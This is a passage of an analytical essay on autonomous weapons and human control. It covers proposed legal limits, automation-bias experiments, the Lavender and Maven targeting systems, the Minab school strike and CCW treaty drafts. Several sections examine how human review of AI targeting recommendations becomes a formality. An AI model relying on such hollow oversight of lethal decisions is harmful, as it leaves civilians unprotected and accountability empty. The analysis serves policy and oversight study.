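Relaxing the assumptions can change the result greatly. If the radar hunter circles for six hours and checks its three lookalikes afresh each hour, it makes 18 checks, and the chance of at least one mistake rises from 6 to about 30 per cent. That is a reason to limit its flight time as well as its search area. But its errors may not be independent. The 2 per cent may come from one rare model of weather radar that the munition always misreads. Checking again would then add no risk, but the munition would be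 dangerous wherever that model was common, even if its average error rate was low. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also exploit it.

Cutting the area reduces the risk of each mission but not necessarily of the whole campaign. If the commander still wants to search all 100 square kilometres, she needs ten missions, and the expected number of false matches returns to 0.06. She lowers the total only by choosing places where hostile radars are likely or lookalikes are rare. But she now makes ten decisions instead of one, each about an area small enough to study. This is close to the new legal judgement before each attack that Article 36 called for.

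The calculation leaves out the people who live near a real radar, who may die even when the munition identifies it correctly. It also leaves out the aircrews who die if the munition misses a radar, and the harm another weapon would have done. It does not set how much risk is acceptable either. A 6 per cent chance of hitting an unstaffed weather station may be tolerable, but the same chance of hitting a busy airport's radar is not.

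### A strict default with exceptions

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, do not look for one threshold that suits every weapon. They propose a strict default and require states to justify any departure from it. Their model starts from three roles that human control must always fulfil:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm.
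- As an *accountability attractor*, a person has enough control for a court to hold them criminally responsible if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, a person ensures that no machine takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property in war.

The fail-safe role rests on the observation that machines and people make different mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers got image-recognition software to mistake a turtle for a rifle, which a soldier would hardly do. So even if the rifle hunter made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, a person might catch some of them. This reason would lose its force if supervisors rarely caught any. The role of moral agency enactor does not depend on the machine making mistakes, and it is the part of the model closest to the views of Asaro and Heyns.

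Amoroso and Tamburrini require an "accountability attractor" to have enough control to deserve blame. The name is unfortunate because it suggests someone employed to take the blame, which is the unfairness that Sparrow feared. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept compensation from states as a substitute for holding a person accountable, because only a criminal conviction declares that somebody did wrong.

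To describe how much control a person has, they adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets that planners chose beforehand; for people or crewed objects in settings such as deserts or the high seas, with no civilians present |
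| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can override it | For purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming shells |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone | Only if area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is still clearly the operator's |

A state that wanted to use level 3 or 4 would have to notify other states, give its legal and ethical reasons, and obtain their agreement to a rule with conditions on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. One such rule might allow level 4 for a weapon that only defends against objects in orderly, predictable surroundings. If a weapon loiters, relies on learned software or operates in a swarm, that counts in favour of levels 1 and 2.

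Amoroso and Tamburrini think that a single rule for all weapons would be either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government held that people exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That standard may work for a fixed target that planners have already located, but it is little help when a weapon searches for targets that nobody has yet found. At the other extreme, a rule that a person must choose every target would ban the guns that protect ships and bases from incoming fire, which few people object to.

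Amoroso and Tamburrini use missiles that need no guidance after launch to illustrate how narrow level 5 should be. If a crew fires a salvo at a line of tanks it has already identified, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the crew has plainly chosen the targets. The Brimstone, a British missile, can also search a box that an operator has marked on the map and strike what it finds there. They regard this as a borderline case and would not exempt it. The original Brimstone did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked urgently for a version that a person could guide by laser.

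Under this model, the radar hunter's operators would have to choose each target when it flies over a populated province, because the munition loiters and radars have crews. Over an empty desert, states might agree to level 3, at which the munition finds a radar and waits for a person to approve the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions seem to allow a half-hour search of the same desert without anyone approving the target. The two accounts differ on whether a commander who has chosen the type of radar, the area and the half-hour period has chosen the target.

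Unlike a list of prohibited weapons, the strict default covers weapons nobody has invented yet. But it requires states to agree. One state could block a sensible exception for defensive guns, and some forces already own weapons that the default would forbid them to use as designed, such as a version of the Harpy that can search for radars for up to nine hours.

### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC would write the main limits directly into a treaty. In its position paper, completed in December 2025, it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. States would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military regardless of how they are being used. They would also limit the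 duration, the area and the number of engagements, and permit use only where there are no civilians. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

The expert group's draft report of July 2026 omitted both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published that August, therefore proposed wording for both. The first clause would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that echoes the treaty against anti-personnel mines, and any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The second would require use to be "restricted to military objectives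 by nature". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the ICRC was still calling for a ban on targeting people.

Both proposals rest on the same reading of the law. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make anywhere in its area before it shuts down would be lawful. She can be satisfied of this only for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change in that time.

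Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, so a person can stop being a lawful target within seconds. There is no agreed way to surrender. Some states regard even the white flag as a request to talk rather than as surrender. A sensor may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier laying down his rifle from one about to raise it. The ICRC adds that a force using large numbers of weapons that could not recognise surrender might in effect be fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors, which the law forbids. It is also concerned about police and criminals using autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office has given a similar warning about armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

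The status of many objects is just as unstable. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front and becomes a civilian object again once it returns to its normal route. A weapon that searches for the kind of truck the enemy uses may find one full of refugees. A warship is far less likely to become a civilian object during a mission.

The legal argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people depends on what machines can recognise. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, but a rifle hunter that worked perfectly would pose none. The ICRC also calls these weapons ethically unacceptable, but its position paper deliberately leaves out the ethical argument. Boulanin and colleagues give part of that argument, citing Heyns's objection that such weapons reduce people to objects.

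The comparison with landmines supports the ban less than the ICRC suggests. The 1997 prohibition did not cover anti-vehicle mines, which is a good precedent for treating people and objects differently. But many mines stay dangerous for decades, while a drone with a thirty-minute battery does not, so the history of mines also supports strict time limits as an alternative to a ban.

The line between people and objects is also hard to defend on moral grounds. The proposed treaty would forbid a drone to target a rifleman on foot but allow it to target a tank with four men inside. This distinction makes sense if the concern is that machines cannot reliably tell who is protected, since tanks are much easier to classify than people. But if the objection is that no machine should decide whether a person dies, the ban should cover the tank crew too. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical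 concerns may extend to people inside vehicles and buildings.

Armies would also give up something of military value. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in favour of regulation, concedes that this value is hard to give up when there is little arms control elsewhere, but concludes that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. The loss may be modest for weapons that guard a border. According to Boulanin and colleagues, robotic sentry guns in 2020 passed control to a person once they had detected someone, and the ban would not affect such guns. The loss would be greater for an army whose enemy can jam the link to the operator.

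The restriction to military objectives by nature excludes some lawful targets, such as a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross. It would hinder an army more if its enemy travelled in civilian pick-up trucks than in tanks. The army could still attack the trucks, though less conveniently, with weapons that a person aims. The restriction also doesn't guarantee that a strike is lawful. An old tank on a plinth outside a town hall may match the target profile perfectly, although destroying it would bring no military advantage, and a radar that is a valid target may stand beside a clinic. The ICRC accepts that such problems remain, which is why it also wants the limits on area, time and civilian presence.

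Some states consider new rules unnecessary because states must already review each new weapon for compliance with existing law. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires, so they will reach different results in their reviews. National policy can also change. The 2012 US directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases but not to select people as targets, and senior officials could approve exceptions.

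### What limits set at launch can preserve

Most of these limits protect people who are not legitimate targets. A narrow profile, a small warhead and an empty search area reduce the number of civilians a weapon is likely to kill. They meet much of Human Rights Watch's concern and of Leveringhaus's charge that using such weapons is reckless. They do not protect an enemy soldier who is a legitimate target, such as Orwell's half-dressed man.

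Limits on area and time can do more, because they bring the macro-choice closer to a choice about one person. Suppose a commander watches a man with a rifle through a camera and sends the rifle hunter to a fifty-metre stretch of ridge, where it will arrive in ten seconds. The software still selects the target, but the man is the only person there, and the commander has considered whether to kill him. She would also have seen if he had been holding up his trousers. Little can change in ten seconds, so she gives up hardly more of her power to refrain than a soldier does when pulling a trigger. If she instead sends the drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour, she has judged only a category of target.

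There is no obvious point between these two cases at which her judgement stops being about him. In practice, forces want weapons that search because their crews cannot see the targets, but a limit tight enough to preserve judgement about the individual removes most of the searching. A commander who already has the man on camera could use an ordinary guided missile.

On longer missions, a supervisor can refrain from an attack only with a working link to the weapon, and the ICRC's fallback does not require such a link. A radar-hunting weapon that destroys itself after thirty minutes is no danger to a shepherd who walks by the next day, but during those thirty minutes nobody can decide to spare the radar's crew. The ICRC could answer that the crew are lawful targets and that its first concern is for people whom the law protects. Someone persuaded by the argument from human agency would still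 regard the inability to spare the crew as a loss.

That person has reason to draw the line elsewhere. Boulanin and colleagues observe that strictly requiring human reasoning about every use of force would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles, rockets and drones. A rule based on whether anyone is inside the target would permit the naval gun but prohibit using the radar hunter against a crewed radar without a person's decision. This rule fits the arguments about pity and judgement better than the ICRC's does. It would be harder to apply, though, because a sensor that recognises a radar may be unable to detect whether anyone is operating it.

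Even a supervised weapon needs a display that shows the operator what a targeted person is doing. A radar symbol looks the same whether a man is aiming a rifle or holding up his trousers. A video link would show the difference, if the operator had time to look.

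## When a person approves strikes without real control

An operator can have a clear video picture, a working link and the authority to cancel, and still approve whatever the machine proposes. Armed forces already put people in this position with *decision-support systems*, software that analyses information and suggests what to do, including what to attack. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because they cannot attack anything themselves. A person has to order the strike, often with an ordinary bomb or missile, so on paper every strike has a human in the loop. Many opponents of autonomous weapons ask for this arrangement. Whether it provides the judgement they value depends on what the person does before approving the strike.

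### How approval becomes a formality

The most obvious problem is lack of time. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes targeting software for the US military. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning strikes on about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person did the same work for about two thousand targets in two weeks in the 2026 war against Iran. If that person worked twelve hours a day, they had about five minutes per target (14 × 12 × 60 ÷ 2,000). In 2003, fifty people working forty hours a week would have had a combined 52 hours per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was describing planning rather than final approval, but planning is when someone would normally notice that a building's use has changed.

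More time would not help a reviewer who has no evidence to check. If the screen shows only a name and a score of 90 per cent, the reviewer cannot tell whether the score is based on an intercepted order or a cousin's phone number. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a further problem, the "triage trap", in which software discards competing possibilities before the commander sees anything. The commander may then deliberate carefully about the one target on the screen and never learn that there were others.

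Reviewers may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one, so better software may weaken the human check on it.

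The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled the system under extreme stress. The passengers would have been safer if the crew had deferred to the system instead of using their own judgement.

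Organisations can also discourage officers from checking targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An officer who rejects many recommendations lowers the number that superiors are watching, much as officers in Vietnam did when they reported body counts honestly.

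Dividing the work among many people creates a different weakness, because each can assume that somebody else has checked. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in five. If they work independently, all three will miss a given error 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if they all consult the same out-of-date record, they will all miss any error in it. It may also be hard to say afterwards who was at fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, warn of an "accountability chasm". They want judges to adapt existing law on commanders and accomplices instead of imposing liability without fault.

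### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments built around a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and its responses were in fact random.

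| | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot looked and behaved like a person made little difference. The participants could not look at the marked image again, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so we do not know whether people would have deferred to a colleague just as often. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The task is most like approving a target based on a score, with no evidence to examine.

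In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and most could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance that they would change it was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it. But because some of the advice was right, these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

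In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

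Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their aversion to algorithms, because it appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The cadets' training may explain why they were harder to mislead, but the experiment could not establish that. The cadets were also students looking at pictures of aircraft, with no lives at stake.

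*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closest to real targeting. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting system in use. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

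This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically obey computers. But comparing two sources of advice does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. A reviewer could be equally suspicious of every recommendation and still approve the wrong ones. The participants also did not face pressure from a superior waiting for a list of targets.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-screen labels affect a gunner's decision to shoot. Trainee Australian officers watched films in which a stranger appeared near their colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The labels identified the stranger or the object correctly, incorrectly or not at all. They had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 trainees who saw clear films, or of 27 others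 who saw blurred ones, though the second group was so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect there.

These trainees ignored the machine but still judged poorly. The researchers used a model to estimate the chance of a correct decision in the clear films about a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label. It was 94 per cent if he held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if he held a harmless, oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve the odds.

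These tasks all involved identifying something, whereas *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied a moral choice. After working for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, 62 American cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant then advised them to minimise total deaths, even though more civilians would die. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those thirty changed again.

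The choice was about millions of deaths, which is very different from approving a strike, and some cadets may have been trying to please the researchers. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants a person in the loop for their moral judgement, since about half of these judgements shifted after a single recommendation. But human advisers had the same effect as robots, so the result is also a reason to worry about ordinary military staff work.

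### Patriot and Lavender

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is closer to an autonomous weapon than to a system that recommends targets, because it can also fire automatically. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment that should have distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an army that routinely relied on the automated settings. Blaming gullible operators would therefore miss much of what went wrong.

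Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, only recommends targets. According to the NZ Herald, it gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. *Black Box Warfare*'s summary of press reports, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. People formally approved each one, but many approvals reportedly took as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

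The Israeli army rejects this description. According to Sharma in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, the army says Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They read later reporting as showing that the important factor was the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

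That explanation only moves the problem. Suppose commanders lower the required score from 90 to 70 per cent. A careful reviewer could spend an hour confirming that a man scores 75 and still approve an attack on someone who has never belonged to a militant group. The NZ Herald adds that several officers worried because reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Without knowing that, leaders could hardly judge how far to trust the intelligence, however long they took.

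### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams were working at once and analysts had chosen some of the targets years earlier.

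The planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank the targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, although a reviewer who receives a legal argument with the target has less reason to work out their own.

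The best-documented failure was an outdated record in the targeting database. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database.

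SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as out of date and that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway, for "expediency". By then, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though it later replaced a few of them.

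AI's role is less clear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that too much reliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, hurried planning and staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. But nothing published so far establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. As of late October, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

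Minab is therefore weak evidence about how well AI identifies targets, but much stronger evidence that human approval can fail to prevent a mistaken strike. People had the authority to stop the attack, years of satellite images and, if CNN's sources are right, a warning that some records were out of date. They still hit the building that an autonomous weapon programmed from the same database would have hit.

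Supporters of such software expect it to make strikes more accurate, which would matter more than any single case. There is little evidence for this. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm.

### What formal approval is worth

One conclusion is that we should judge control by what people can know and do before a strike, whatever their place in the loop. The tracking condition suggests a test. If the target had been a school, would the reviewer have found out, and could they then have stopped the attack? At Minab, the answer to the first question was evidently no. If a commander studies an empty desert and then launches a radar-hunting weapon to search it for half an hour, that weapon may be under better control than an air strike someone approves in 20 seconds.

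Another conclusion is that formal approval protects people so little that there is less moral difference between weapons that require it and autonomous weapons. Defenders of autonomous weapons can then argue that removing an ineffective reviewer does no harm. Opponents can argue that a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not address much of what they object to.

The difference shrinks more under some objections than others. It almost disappears for Asaro, who requires an informed and considered decision about each use of force. For Leveringhaus some difference remains, because the hurried reviewer can still refuse, though knowing no more about the victim than the bomber pilot over Kosovo did. For Skerker, Purves and Jenkins the difference should not shrink at all, because a person does the targeting even if that person barely looks at the screen, but it is hard to believe that such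 a cursory review could matter so much.

Shereshevsky is concerned about the scale of AI targeting even when every reviewer is careful. In his illustration, human analysts might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find fifty a day, more than 180 times the rate. Armies have often spared lawful targets only because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all, and a reviewer who checks only whether each target is lawful will not restore that limit.

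Still, the second conclusion goes too far if it means that a reviewer is inherently useless. A commander can give a reviewer more time, better information and permission to say no, and these changes only help if there is a reviewer to use them. But until a force makes them, having someone approve each strike mainly provides a person to blame. It would be unfair to punish an officer who had 20 seconds to review a strike for missing something the whole organisation had missed for years.

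### Measures that improve checking

Giving reviewers more detail has the best support from a military experiment. In the Israeli study, it removed the gap between people's willingness to act on information from software and from an officer. The researchers also say that explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But reviewers who trust software more will also approve more of its mistakes unless the extra detail exposes them, so a smaller gap is not in itself an improvement. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. They favour designs that make users verify the output for themselves.

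Information about the adviser's testing affected the West Point cadets more than comparable civilians. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed testing was still under way. Among the civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. This fits the idea that military education teaches people when to trust a system, though cadets and civilians differ in other ways.

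Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced excessive trust in an earlier experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals. Participants in the drone simulation had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Deliberating first is probably not enough when people cannot check who is right.

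Shereshevsky and Shany propose changes to the law as well as to what reviewers see on screen. One proposal is to presume that a strike recommended by software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would reduce the number of strikes that reviewers have to consider, although an enemy might respond by moving more of its soldiers among civilians.

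None of these measures would have corrected the record at Minab. To catch the error, a reviewer needed a source other than the targeting database. According to Albergotti, a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and software that compares old and new satellite images might have detected the new walls and entrance. A force could also block strikes on any target with an out-of-date record until someone rechecks it. Spending ten minutes checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 14 reviewers one twelve-hour shift.

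## What states have agreed about human control

Each armed force decides how long a reviewer may spend on a target and what the reviewer gets to see. Many opponents of autonomous weapons want states to agree on a common standard instead. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the American delegation in Geneva, describes human control as the most challenging issue before the Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed it since 2017. The group works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a sentence. Its drafts therefore give a fair idea of how much of the concept all the parties can accept.

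### Judgement or control

Most participating states want a rule requiring autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control" at all times. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from its own policy. From 2024, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise in his drafts. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, treats such phrases as if they described different levels of human control on a single scale.

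The nouns also differ in meaning, since judgement is something a person does and control is a relation between a person and a weapon. A commander who studies an empty desert and then sends the radar hunter over it, with no means of recalling it, has clearly exercised judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would disagree with many campaigners about whether she also controls the munition. According to Just Security, many states reject the American phrase because it does not require enough human involvement with the weapon itself.

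In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, explains that the delegation thought this phrase better reflected the flexible standard in American policy. Good faith is an easy standard to meet, because a commander who honestly but wrongly believes that her munition avoids people is acting in good faith, although she fails the tracing condition. "Care" might make the standard stricter, since a careful commander would have checked.

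Varella (2026), writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations thought the American proposal too weak. Some states objected to the word "control" because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that the group should ask whether a safeguard deals with this century's problems, regardless of the wording of older treaties.

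Governments can accept the phrase "context-appropriate" without resolving a further disagreement about when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces questions that the chair put to delegations in 2025. He asked whether people must always exercise judgement and control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether in some situations they can do so indirectly, before the weapon selects anything. The second option would mean that the macro-choice is sometimes enough, which Asaro would deny.

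### The American directive in 2026

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. The appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and the function. For example, according to the Lieber Institute commentary, a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

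American diplomats defend this flexibility by arguing that existing law already demands human judgement in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions. They also say that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies accept no such limits, and that a rule about control is unnecessary because the people who design, approve and use a weapon remain accountable.

The ICRC (2026) agrees with much of the first argument, holding that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement about the particular context, but it concludes that states should write down what this requires. The argument about enemies is a reason to bind them to the same treaty, though the argument is stronger if they would sign and then cheat. The argument from accountability is the weakest of the three. At Minab, people were formally responsible for the strike throughout, but they still approved an attack on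 a school.

American policy may become looser. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions while keeping their basic structure. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the latest version the Pentagon has published appears to be the one from January 2023.

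Other documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. In the doctrine's chapter on the future, the Pentagon envisions AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". In the autumn Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

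When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the department making a similar statement and attributing the rule to Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is much looser than requiring a human in the loop. The 2012 directive, for example, let supervised weapons defend ships and bases without a person approving each shot. American officials object that states interpret "meaningful human control" differently, but the department evidently interprets its own phrase inconsistently too.

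### Terms that AI companies have set

Similar words have appeared in the Pentagon's disputes with its AI suppliers. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The government responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", and an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by October, C4ISRNET reported.

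Varella quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the reasons for the refusal. Amodei said that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers does not yet exist. A company that held these objections could drop its restriction once the models and the oversight improved, whereas Asaro would want the restriction to stay.

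OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. Under the reported wording, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, the clause may forbid very little, because it applies only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 refers to judgement, no treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and American diplomats were rejecting the term "human control" in Geneva at about the same time.

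### The drafts of December and July

The chair's drafts went further than these phrases because they listed measures. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it by taking five measures, among others:

- They operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
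- They ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- They ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- They ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
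- They confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

A crew that sent the radar hunter over an empty desert for half an hour could meet every measure on the list if the munition then destroyed itself. The rifle hunter would be hard to reconcile with the restriction to military objects, since it attacks people. The other measures do not clearly exclude it, because a force can also limit where and for how long it operates.

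The list gives no numbers, so a limit on duration could be thirty minutes or nine hours. Its verb is "should", which diplomats use for recommendations. It also allows self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation, as the ICRC's proposals do, so a force could comply without giving anyone the means to call off an attack.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an earlier, stricter draft from November 2024 prohibited states from using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The version from thirteen months later dropped this ban. It described human control as "needed" for compliance and recommended ways of achieving it.

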